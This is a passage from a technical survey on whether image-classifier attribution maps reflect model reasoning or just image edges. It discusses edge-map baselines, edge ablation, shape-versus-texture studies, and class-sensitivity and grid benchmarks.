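| Edge map | 0.650 | 0.380 | +0.015 [−0.009, +0.040] | −0.037 [−0.085, +0.005] |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | +0.176 [+0.139, +0.220] | +0.113 [+0.062, +0.155] |
| Attention rollout | 0.420 | 0.360 | +0.159 [+0.126, +0.197] | +0.078 [+0.056, +0.100] |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.180 | +0.119 [+0.088, +0.158] | +0.069 [+0.048, +0.092] |
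| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.466 | +0.155 [+0.124, +0.193] | +0.059 [+0.026, +0.089] |

The edge map scored highest in the pointing game among maps that gave a usable result on all 200 photographs. RISE scored 0.800, but only five of its maps had any positive values. The edge map succeeded on 130 photographs and occlusion on 121, but Kuturin and colleagues give no interval for the difference, so it is safer to call the two similar. In the causal test, occlusion was clearly better than noise, but the edge map was not.

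The two results differ because a location score doesn't measure how the model uses the pixels. Each edit inserted an object or repainted a region, and objects tend to have more edges than blurred backgrounds or empty tabletops, so an edge map can find many of the edits from the picture alone. But the evidence that an image is synthetic may be a faint texture spread over the whole frame, in which case blurring the sharpest parts may not lower the model's score more than blurring random parts.

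A map can also do well in the causal test and badly on location, as integrated gradients did. The target regions may partly explain the poor location score. GPT Image made a median of 34.5 per cent of its changes outside the region it was asked to edit, compared with about 1 per cent or less for the other two tools. A map that marked these changes would be correct about the model but still lose points on location. The model also classified 125 of the 200 edited photographs as real, and there may have been little evidence of editing to find in those.

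Although blurring tends to favour maps that find edges, the edge map had only a small advantage in this causal test, with an interval that includes zero. This is some evidence that the model does not respond to sharp detail as such. The edge map may still have some value, since a larger sample could reveal a small effect.

The results depended on the version of the model. With an earlier version, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map was clearly better than noise at lowering the score. That model's output hardly changed from picture to picture, so there was little for the maps to explain. With the final version, twelve of the seventeen maps were clearly better than noise on edited photographs, and eight were on generated ones.

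The main limitation is that Kuturin and colleagues removed regions from the final model's pictures only by blurring them. Their version of occlusion also blurs regions, so the test favours it. On the earlier model, they also tried replacing regions with the average colour. With that replacement, the advantage of their region-based methods changed from negative to positive, and that of the edge map changed from positive to negative. All these intervals included zero, so the reversal may be noise, but it is reason enough not to rely on one kind of removal. The researchers' own standard requires an advantage under more than one kind, so even occlusion has not met it here. The intervals in the table are also somewhat too narrow because they treat different edits of the same scene as independent.

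### Beating the best blind control

Kuturin and colleagues accept a map as an explanation only if the interval for its paired advantage over the best control map made without the detector lies entirely above zero. This is stricter than requiring it to beat noise, because a blob or an edge map can score well without using the model. The best control varies between tests. The edge map scored highest among the controls in the pointing game and the blob did in average precision, while noise beat both in the causal test on generated images.

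The paper does not fully apply the rule to the edited photographs. Its causal test uses noise as the reference, although the centred blob had a higher average (+0.037). The methods that beat noise by a wide margin would probably also beat the blob, but one of the twelve that beat noise did so by only 0.045, and the paper does not report that method's paired difference from the blob.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, show how much the choice of control can matter for video classifiers. They scored each map by the model's average output as they added the highest-ranked patches, minus its average output as they removed them. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects, noise scored −0.031, a centred map 0.101 and integrated gradients 0.205. Integrated gradients therefore beat noise by 0.236 but the centred map by only 0.104. On instructional videos from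 the COIN dataset, the centred map scored just 0.009, making it a much weaker baseline. Neither control used the content of the video, so the study does not show how an edge map would have scored.

If a researcher picks the best control after seeing the scores, she will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance in that sample, which makes the score to beat slightly too high. She can avoid this by using separate photographs to choose the control.

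### Birds and tools

A researcher can apply the same control to a gap between classes by calculating the gap twice, once with attribution maps and once with edge maps. In a hypothetical example, the researcher plays the pointing game on 200 photographs of birds and 200 of tools, counting how often a map's brightest point falls on the object.

| | Birds | Tools | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
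| Edge maps | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The attribution maps score better than the edge maps in both classes, but this is little help in interpreting the gap between the classes. Edge maps alone produce a gap of 0.12, so the attribution maps' gap of 0.15 is weak evidence that the model treats birds and tools differently. The remaining 0.03 may reflect something beyond edges, but it is not an estimate of the model's effect.

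Subtracting 0.12 from 0.15 assumes that each point of edge-map score adds one point to the attribution score. If each point adds only half a point, edges account for 0.06 of the gap and leave 0.09. If each adds 1.25 points, edges account for the whole gap. She can't tell from the edge-map control which of these is right. And if the model recognises birds by their outlines, part of the 0.12 may belong to the effect she wants to measure.

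Object size alone could produce both gaps. Suppose birds cover 25 per cent of their pictures and tools cover 10 per cent. Noise maps would then score 0.25 and 0.10, also a gap of 0.15. To correct for chance, she can convert each score $s$ to $(s-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the object's share of the picture. The attribution scores become 0.60 and 0.50, and the edge scores 0.55 and 0.49. The gaps shrink to 0.10 and 0.06, and the remainder grows to 0.04. If she instead divides each score by $c$, tools score higher than birds with both kinds of map. The scale she chooses therefore affects the size of the remainder and even the direction of the class gap.

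Object size can also change how well an attribution map scores relative to a control. Kuturin and colleagues compared the average precision of their region ensemble with that of the centred blob on all 368 edited photographs, using their earlier model. The ensemble scored 0.098 [0.026, 0.169] higher for edits covering 1 to 5 per cent of the frame, but 0.160 [0.093, 0.238] lower for edits covering more than 35 per cent. If one class had small objects and another had large ones, subtracting the control's gap between the classes from the ensemble's could therefore leave a difference of about 0.26, even with the same model and method for both. They did not break down the edge map's results by edit size, but using the edge map as the control could cause the same problem.

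The limited number of photographs also makes the remainder uncertain. The researcher would bootstrap it by resampling photographs within each class, keeping each attribution map paired with its edge map. If exactly one of the two maps hits the object in 20 per cent of photographs in each class, the 95 per cent interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.06 to 0.12. She would need roughly 1,700 photographs per class for the interval to exclude zero, and even then the remainder could come from object size.

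## Removing edges from the map or the image

The edge-map control leaves the photographs and attribution maps unchanged. A researcher can also remove the edges from either and check whether the gap between birds and market stalls remains. The names "edge ablation" and "edge-only test" can refer to three procedures used to answer different questions.

| Procedure | Input | Steps | Output | Question |
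|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-pixel exclusion | A finished attribution map and an edge map of the same picture | Drop the pixels on or near edges and summarise the rest | A summary of the map away from edges | Is there a class gap away from edges? |
| Edge suppression | A photograph and a filter or replacement | Weaken the edges, run the model again and make a new map | A new class score and a new map | Does the gap depend on those edges being in the picture? |
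| Edge-only images | A photograph and an edge detector | Keep only the edges and run the model on them | A class score and a map for a line drawing | Are contours enough for the model to recognise the class, or to produce the gap? |

### Dropping pixels near edges

In edge-pixel exclusion, the researcher marks the edges with a detector, widens each one by a pixel or two, deletes those positions from the attribution map and recalculates the summary. The edges need widening because attribution spreads to neighbouring pixels. In the one-layer network described earlier, the bright band across a step was four pixels wide, but a thresholded Sobel map may mark only two of those pixels. Edge-pixel exclusion hardly works for Grad-CAM, whose cells can be 32 pixels across, because pixels just outside the deleted band have almost the same score as those inside it.

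Excluding edges removes more area from classes with many edges. In the constructed example of birds and stalls, edges cover 5 per cent of a bird picture and 30 per cent of a stall picture. If the edges are strips two pixels wide, adding one pixel on each side doubles their area, to 10 per cent of the bird picture and as much as 60 per cent of the stall picture. Nearly all of the bird picture remains, but the stall is reduced to the plain insides of its crates and awnings.

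This unequal loss can create a gap between classes even when the original maps have none. Suppose each map has the same score everywhere, and the researcher drops only the edge pixels. Out of every hundred pixels, 95 remain in the bird picture and 70 in the stall picture. If she still counts the top five, those pixels account for 5.3 per cent of the remaining attribution for the bird and 7.1 per cent for the stall. Counting the top 5 per cent of the remaining pixels fixes this problem, but total attribution, for example, would still fall by 5 per cent for the bird and 30 per cent for the stall.

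She therefore needs a comparison that drops the same number of non-edge pixels from each picture. The table shows this comparison for the constructed map in which edge pixels score 10 and all others score 1, measured by the share of attribution on the top 5 per cent of the remaining pixels.

| Pixels dropped | Bird | Stall | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 21.0 points |
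| Edge pixels | 5.0 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 0 points |
| As many non-edge pixels | 33.9 per cent | 10.3 per cent | 23.6 points |

The gap vanishes when she drops the edge pixels but not when she drops non-edge pixels, so lost area does not explain the change. If dropping non-edge pixels had also closed the gap, she could not have concluded anything about edges.

She should draw the non-edge pixels from the object and the background in the same proportions as the edge pixels, and average over many random draws. This comparison is impossible when the edge band covers more than half of a region, as in a stall picture that loses 60 per cent. The most crowded pictures therefore limit how wide the band can be.

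### Weakening edges in the photograph

Suppressing edges in the image produces a new class score and a new attribution map, which need separate analysis. The change in score shows how the model responds, without relying on an attribution method. The map can change because the model responds differently, but also because some attribution methods copy image structure into the map. For example, integrated gradients with a blurred baseline multiplies gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Blurring the photograph shrinks that difference at edges, regardless of what the model has learned.

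*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured what common alterations do to 800 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how much high-frequency energy, which reflects fine texture, remains after each alteration, and gives two measures of how well edges survive. Edge similarity compares the Sobel maps before and after the alteration, and gradient correlation compares the changes in brightness from pixel to pixel. An unaltered photograph scores 1 on all three measures.

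| Alteration | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Box blur | 0.148 | 0.436 | 0.289 |
| Patch rotation | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |
| Patch shuffle | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

The bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar, so it smooths texture and keeps strong outlines. An edge control should do the opposite, but the filter is useful for checking whether texture alone explains a gap. Gaussian blur weakens outlines but removes even more of the fine texture. Patch shuffle cuts the picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them, while patch rotation turns each square in place. Both break the contours and preserve the texture inside the squares, but they create new edges where the squares meet. The score of 1.000 for high-frequency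 energy doesn't reflect these added edges, because Burgert and colleagues cap the measure at 1.

Each of these alterations removes other detail along with the outlines, and the same filter can remove more detail from one class than from another. Researchers should therefore report how much edge strength and texture each class lost.

### What to put in place of an edge

A researcher can also replace only the pixels in a band along each edge. Filling the band with plain grey is a poor choice because it redraws the outline, which may also have happened in the remove-and-retrain benchmark.

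The deletion test replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest and measures how fast the model's score falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of replacement affects the results. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using 11 replacements that included noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement to another.

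They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where each pixel $x_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score. Setting the pixel to zero removes $w_i x_i$, so gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible ranking. Adding random noise $\xi$ to the pixel changes the score by $w_i\xi$, which does not depend on the pixel's value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. In a constructed example, a bright feather has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, while a dark branch has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5. Setting each to zero changes the score by 0.18 for the feather and 0.05 for the branch. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 0.10 for the feather and 0.25 for the branch, so the branch matters more. The gap between two classes can depend on the replacement in the same way if one class has brighter images.

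Picard and colleagues also found that the replacements that removed the most information moved the pictures furthest from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training picture in the network's internal features. A drop in the bird score after edge suppression could therefore mean either that the model relied on the outlines or that the edited picture was too unlike its training data. They obtained a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data with a replacement image optimised for each model so that the activations entering the last layer were close to zero.

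Inpainting, in which a generative model fills a hole with content that suits its surroundings, gives more natural pictures but can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Inpainting the snow produces more snow, and inpainting the dog adds snow, which strengthens the evidence. Similarly, if a bird's outline is removed, leaving feathers on one side of the hole and sky on the other, the generative model will probably draw a new outline between them.

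Working in medical imaging, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. A baseline image for integrated gradients should contain almost no evidence for the class, be a plausible image of its kind, and stay close to the original. All-zero, blurred and noise images generally fail the second condition, so the researchers instead generate a healthy version of each patient's image. A bird has no natural version without an outline, so edge suppression can only approximate this standard. Many real photographs have blurred backgrounds, so blurring the reeds behind a bird is less likely to disrupt the model's predictions than blurring the bird.

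### A matched ablation of heart ultrasound

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, give a good example of separating the effect of removing something from the effect of what replaces it. Their models use ultrasound video to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The design would also suit edge suppression, although the experiment did not involve object classes or isolate edges.

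They laid a 7 by 7 grid over each video and marked the cells that lay at least partly inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle. In all 32 frames, they filled those cells with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound image. This composition-matched replacement destroys the structure without leaving a black hole to which the model might react. They then did the same to an equal number of cells elsewhere and calculated

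$$u=|\mathrm{EF}_{\mathrm{abl}}-\mathrm{EF}_0|-|\mathrm{EF}_{\mathrm{ctl}}-\mathrm{EF}_0|$$

where $\mathrm{EF}_0$ is the original estimate, $\mathrm{EF}_{\mathrm{abl}}$ the estimate after replacing the ventricle, and $\mathrm{EF}_{\mathrm{ctl}}$ the estimate after replacing the control region.

Because the filling is random, Han and Kim repeated the measurement in two independent batches of three draws. If $A$ and $B$ are a case's averages in the two batches, the reliability is

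$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}\big((A+B)/2\big)}$$

which is 1 when the batches agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so random variation in the filling had little effect on the results.

The table compares this ablation with the usual measure, which is the share of the highlighted area inside the ventricle divided by the same share for random maps. VideoMAE is a transformer and R(2+1)D is a convolutional network.

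| Model and patients | Overlap, relative to chance | Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to control | Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62 per cent |
| R(2+1)D, adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13 per cent |
| R(2+1)D, children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17 per cent |

For adults, the models' overlap scores differ by 18 per cent, but their dependence on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. The comparison between adults and children is closer to a class gap, since it involves two groups of images and one kind of network. In that comparison, overlap is higher for children but dependence on the ventricle is lower.

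The result also depended on how much Han and Kim removed. When they replaced the ventricle in only the two frames that had an expert tracing, the effect on VideoMAE was no larger than that of replacing the control region (a ratio of 0.95). The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. Similarly, a model may recognise a bird in a photograph from whatever part of its outline the researcher leaves intact, so a small effect does not prove that the model ignores outlines.

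The replacement pixels come from outside the ventricle, so if the ventricle is darker than its surroundings, the ablation changes brightness as well as structure. The control region receives pixels more like its own, so subtracting its effect does not correct for the brightness change. The replacement pixels are also drawn independently, so they form a speckle full of sharp edges. For an edge experiment, smooth patches taken from either side of the outline would be better.

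To apply the design to birds and stalls, the researcher would replace the pixels along the edges, then replace a control band of equal area away from them. In a constructed example, replacing the edges lowers the class score by 3.0 for birds and 2.5 for stalls, while replacing the control bands lowers it by 0.5 for birds and 2.0 for stalls. Subtracting the control drop from the edge drop gives an edge effect of 2.5 for birds and 0.5 for stalls, so the classes differ by 2.0 rather than 0.5.

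### Showing the model only edges

*The Shape of Events* (2026) makes edge-only images by converting each ImageNet photograph to greyscale, applying a Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1$, and running the Canny detector with thresholds of 89 and 230 on the 0–255 scale. For a related test with silhouettes, it separates the object from the background with a segmentation network and converts the result to a binary mask. It then resizes and crops both kinds of image in the same way as ordinary photographs.

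Shrinking an image after edge detection usually blends a one-pixel line with the black around it, so the model receives fainter lines from a large image than from a small one. Resizing before edge detection is safer, as it is for edge density.

Accuracy on edge-only images shows how well a model can classify using edges alone, but not whether it relies on them in photographs. One network might recognise most line drawings of birds but identify birds in photographs by colour. Another might rely on contours in photographs but fail on drawings because it has never seen white lines on black.

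Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) encountered this second problem in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They turned 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, into silhouettes and Canny drawings. People and four convolutional networks recognised almost all the original photographs. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was larger on the drawings. The researchers did not treat this as proof that the networks ignored shape, because the drawings looked so unlike the training photographs.

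### Texture or shape

Geirhos and colleagues instead made 1,280 cue-conflict images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. One of their examples is a cat with the skin of an elephant. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a 2026 critique, gives the standard measure:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match each cue. People scored 95.9 per cent, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. The measure leaves out answers that matched neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81 per cent. The low score was therefore largely a result of the training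 data, not a fixed property of the architecture.

Burgert and colleagues disputed the conclusion that such networks depend mainly on texture. The texture in cue-conflict images fills the background as well as the object, and it often includes pieces of contour, a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also illustrates. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. More fundamentally, the cue a network follows when two cues conflict may not be the one it needs in ordinary photographs.

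They therefore weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each network and a group of 20 people retained.

| | Shuffled in a 3 by 3 grid | Shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
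| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older kind of network relies mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. But shuffling adds artificial edges to the pictures. To estimate their effect, the researchers drew the borders of an 8 by 8 grid onto unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy with these lines and 7 per cent after full shuffling, so the lines could account for about half of the loss. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 91 and 35 per cent, so the lines explain much less of its loss.

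They also analysed all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately. The average class kept 24 per cent of its accuracy after shuffling in a 6 by 6 grid and 62 per cent after bilateral filtering, and 88 per cent of classes lost more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering. Bookstalls, corn, stone walls and zebras were among the exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape, while Chesapeake Bay retrievers and stingrays depended unusually heavily on texture. The paper does not give accuracy figures for these classes. Classes may well differ, but the bookstall result could also arise because a shuffled bookstall still contains rows of books, so shuffling may have removed less of the evidence.

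Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raised this objection against the comparison of shape and texture. They describe each picture with fixed, hand-designed features and calculate $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their Semantic Degradation Index is

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

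which is zero if an alteration leaves the categories as easy to separate as before. At similar values of this index, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy after Gaussian blur than after grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape under these two alterations.

This does not fully reverse the 2025 result, because Jiang and colleagues both changed the alterations and matched their strength. Gaussian blur also weakens outlines, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from edges. They also fitted up to 512 components to only 800 clean pictures, so some of the separation between categories was probably overfitting, which almost any alteration would reduce. The balance between shape and texture remains uncertain, but their objection applies equally to gaps between classes,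 because the same filter may remove more useful information from birds than from stalls. The index covers all 16 categories together, so comparing two classes would require a separate measure of the damage to each.

### If the class gap vanishes, shrinks or stays

The table assumes that the researcher has made the comparisons described above, including the one with non-edge pixels.

| Procedure | Gap vanishes | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
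|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-pixel exclusion | The difference lay on or near edges | Some of it lay near edges; the rest may include attribution that spread beyond the band | The difference also exists away from the marked edges |
| Edge suppression | The gap needed those edges, or the model no longer recognises the pictures | The edges probably contributed, but the decrease does not measure their exact share | The gap did not need the edges that the filter removed |
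| Edge-only images | Contours alone do not produce the gap, or the model cannot interpret line drawings | Contours alone can produce a smaller gap | Contours alone can produce the gap, but something else may produce it in photographs |

The map alone cannot show whether edges are a confounder or a mediator, but the class scores after edge suppression can help distinguish the two. If the gap vanishes and the scores fall no further than they do when control bands are suppressed, the edges in the maps probably came from the attribution method. If the bird score falls much further than the stall score after a similar loss of edges, the model probably uses contours more for birds, and a control that removes the gap removes a real difference.

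## Comparing classes within one image or across matched images

A researcher can compare classes under conditions where the edges are already the same, instead of removing the edges. The strictest way is to make the maps for both classes from a single photograph. If the question is about different photographs, she can pair ones with similar edges.

### Two target classes, one photograph

A classifier gives every photograph a score for every class, so a researcher can make one attribution map for "bird" and another for "market stall" from the same picture. The edges are identical, so any difference between the two maps comes from the target class. (LIME, RISE and SmoothGrad use random draws, which need to be the same for both maps.)

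We can divide the class gap into two parts by making both maps for both sets of photographs. The table gives the average share of attribution on the top 5 per cent of pixels in a constructed example.

| Photographs | Map for "bird" | Map for "market stall" |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 34.5 per cent | 32.5 per cent |
| Stalls | 15.5 per cent | 13.5 per cent |

The original 21-point gap compares bird maps of bird photographs with stall maps of stall photographs. Changing the photographs for the same target changes concentration by 19 points, while changing the target on the same photographs changes it by only 2, so most of the gap comes from the photographs. Edges don't account for all 19 points, because the two sets of photographs also show different objects. The 2 points may understate how differently the model treats the classes, because a "market stall" map of a bird shows only the few parts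 of the picture that resemble a stall.

Even with identical edges, the size of the difference between two maps can depend on the edges. Suppose a method multiplies the relevance $r_c(p)$ of pixel $p$ to class $c$ by the edge strength $e(p)$. The difference between the maps for classes $A$ and $B$ is then

$$e(p)\,\big(r_A(p)-r_B(p)\big)$$

which is larger in total for a crowded picture than for a plain one, even if the relevance differs by the same amount in both. A nonzero difference shows that the target matters, but its size is not directly comparable between photographs.

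### The class-sensitivity test in CASE

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, used this kind of comparison to test whether attribution methods respond to the target class. For each photograph, they made maps for the two classes that the network considered most likely. They then calculated the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map:

$$F=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{k}$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of top pixels, and $k$ is the number of pixels in each. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 5 per cent on average. A method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that its median overlap was below 50 per cent.

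The paper that introduced CASE tests it and five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It presents the ImageNet overlaps as histograms and p-values, without averages. The table gives the p-values, and a value below 0.05 is a pass.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.02 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | < 0.0001 |
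| AblationCAM | 1.00 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The five existing methods failed in 10 of 20 combinations. In nine of those, the p-value was 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the overlaps were mostly above 50 per cent. The test is also lenient, since a method could pass with maps that typically overlap by 45 per cent, nine times the overlap expected by chance.

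Half of the passes came from DenseNet, and they depended on the choice of layer. When Williamson and colleagues used the network's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, every existing method except ScoreCAM failed, with p-values of 1.00. The convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier in DenseNet-201, so its maps leave out most of the evidence that the network uses. The normalisation layer's maps are more complete, so its less favourable result is probably the more relevant one. The team also retrained DenseNet five times on a second dataset, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), and all the methods passed each time. They did not report CIFAR-100 results for the other three networks.

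The maps for two classes can overlap heavily even if the method does more than mark edges. The two most likely classes are often similar, such as "green lizard" and "American chameleon" in one of the paper's examples, and a faithful method should highlight the same animal for both. Coarse maps also make overlap more likely. On a 7 by 7 grid like the ones Nishankar and colleagues describe, the top 5 per cent of the picture covers only about two and a half cells, so two maps with the same brightest cell already overlap considerably. A photograph that contains both a bird and a stall would be a better test, because the evidence for the two classes is in different places.

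CASE reduces the overlap by removing the part of the class gradient that the target shares with classes the network often confuses with it. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient of the target's score with respect to the last-layer activations and $\bar\gamma$ is the average gradient for the confused classes, the corrected gradient is

$$\gamma_u^{\perp}=\gamma_u-\frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

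CASE passed on all four networks, but its gradient correction partly guarantees that result. If two classes are each other's only contrast class and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the corrected gradients have a similarity of −0.9. Two classes with almost the same evidence would therefore get nearly opposite gradients. CASE normally averages over several confused classes, which weakens this effect.

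On every network, removing the top 5 per cent of pixels lowered confidence about as much with CASE as with Grad-CAM, so CASE's more distinct maps did not identify more influential pixels. CASE is useful for finding what separates a lizard from a chameleon, but a researcher should not use the low overlap between its maps to estimate how differently the network treats the two classes.

### Grids of photographs

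Few photographs contain clear evidence for several unrelated classes, so researchers have joined photographs together. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and made attribution maps for one of the classes. They used two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and chose only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target photograph:

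$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the target photograph, and $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$. A uniform map scores 0.25.

This design keeps the whole grid fixed while the target changes, which makes it hard for an edge map to score well. An edge map is the same for every target, so its four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25.

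Edges can still create a gap between classes in a grid. Suppose a bird and a market stall appear side by side, with the same edge densities as before (5 per cent for the bird and 30 per cent for the stall). If a map gives edge pixels a score of 10 and other pixels 1, the stall receives 72 per cent of the attribution and the bird 28 per cent, whatever the target. To correct for this, a researcher can calculate how much the bird's share rises when the target changes from "market stall" to "bird" (a rise of zero for the edge map).

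Rao and colleagues applied gradient-based methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, to the whole network. Positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. Applied only to the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, blurring the whole-network integrated-gradients maps with a kernel 257 pixels wide made them outperform Grad-CAM. The maps therefore contained information about the target, but it was visible only after averaging over a large area.

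Attribution on the wrong photograph may still be correct. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the dog in the lower right affected the score of the breed in the upper left. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test, DiFull, in which each photograph has its own classification head and cannot influence the others' scores. There, they put photographs of the same class in the upper left and lower right. Only the upper-left one could have affected the score, but Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activations.

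Guided backpropagation and the other gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly in DiFull because the gradient is zero wherever the network has no connection. These scores don't rule out edge bias, because the tests don't measure where attribution falls within the target photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. An edge map cropped to that photograph would also score a perfect 1.

Joining photographs into a grid adds straight edges where they meet. If each picture is 224 pixels wide, a one-pixel line along its two inner sides covers 0.9 per cent of its area. This could raise edge density from 5 to 5.9 per cent in a picture of a bird and from 30 to 30.6 per cent in a picture of a stall. The join is also more visible where a dark picture meets a bright one, so its strength can differ between classes. Randomising each picture's position and neighbours helps to balance this. DiFull avoids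 the problem by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used similar grids, or mosaics, with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. They expected a method unable to distinguish the classes to probably highlight general features such as edges. For a ResNet-50, the share of positive attribution on the target photographs was much lower for two similar breeds, the Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, than for tabby cats and sports cars. This result doesn't separate edge bias from shared evidence, since features of one breed can also support the other. Fresz et al. also note that a map with all its attribution on a single pixel of a target photograph would score perfectly.

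*DAVE* (2026) applies grids to vision transformers. In an ordinary vision transformer, each patch can use information from any other patch starting in the first layer, so the photographs in a grid can influence one another more directly than in a convolutional network.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, held the image fixed and changed what the network had learned. They cut objects of ten classes out of COCO photographs and pasted them into scenes of ten classes, making 1,000 images for each combination of object and scene class. Each object was between a third and a half the size of the scene and was placed at a random position. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

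The networks learned to use different parts of the pictures. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about chance, but slightly raised the scene network's, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. A faithful attribution map should therefore be much brighter on a pasted dog for the object network than for the scene network, even though the edges in the picture are identical.

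Yang and Kim also varied how informative a dog was about the scene. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them from test pictures of that class lowered accuracy from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs appeared in every class, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance. Guided backpropagation's attribution changed very little, and the dog's edges stayed visible throughout.

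In another test, Yang and Kim optimised a dog-shaped patch so that adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. Most methods still gave the patch much more attribution than the scene behind it had received, in over 80 per cent of pictures. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM were the exceptions. This is evidence that visible structure attracts attribution, but some of the high attributions may have been correct. A patch can leave the output unchanged if it contains strong evidence both for and against a class, and Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions.

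The outline of a pasted object is abrupt and may be sharper than that of an object in an ordinary photograph. The outline is the same for the object and scene networks, so it does not confound the comparison between them, but it may still change what they learn. An object network could use a sharp, closed contour to find the object, while a scene network could learn to ignore such contours.

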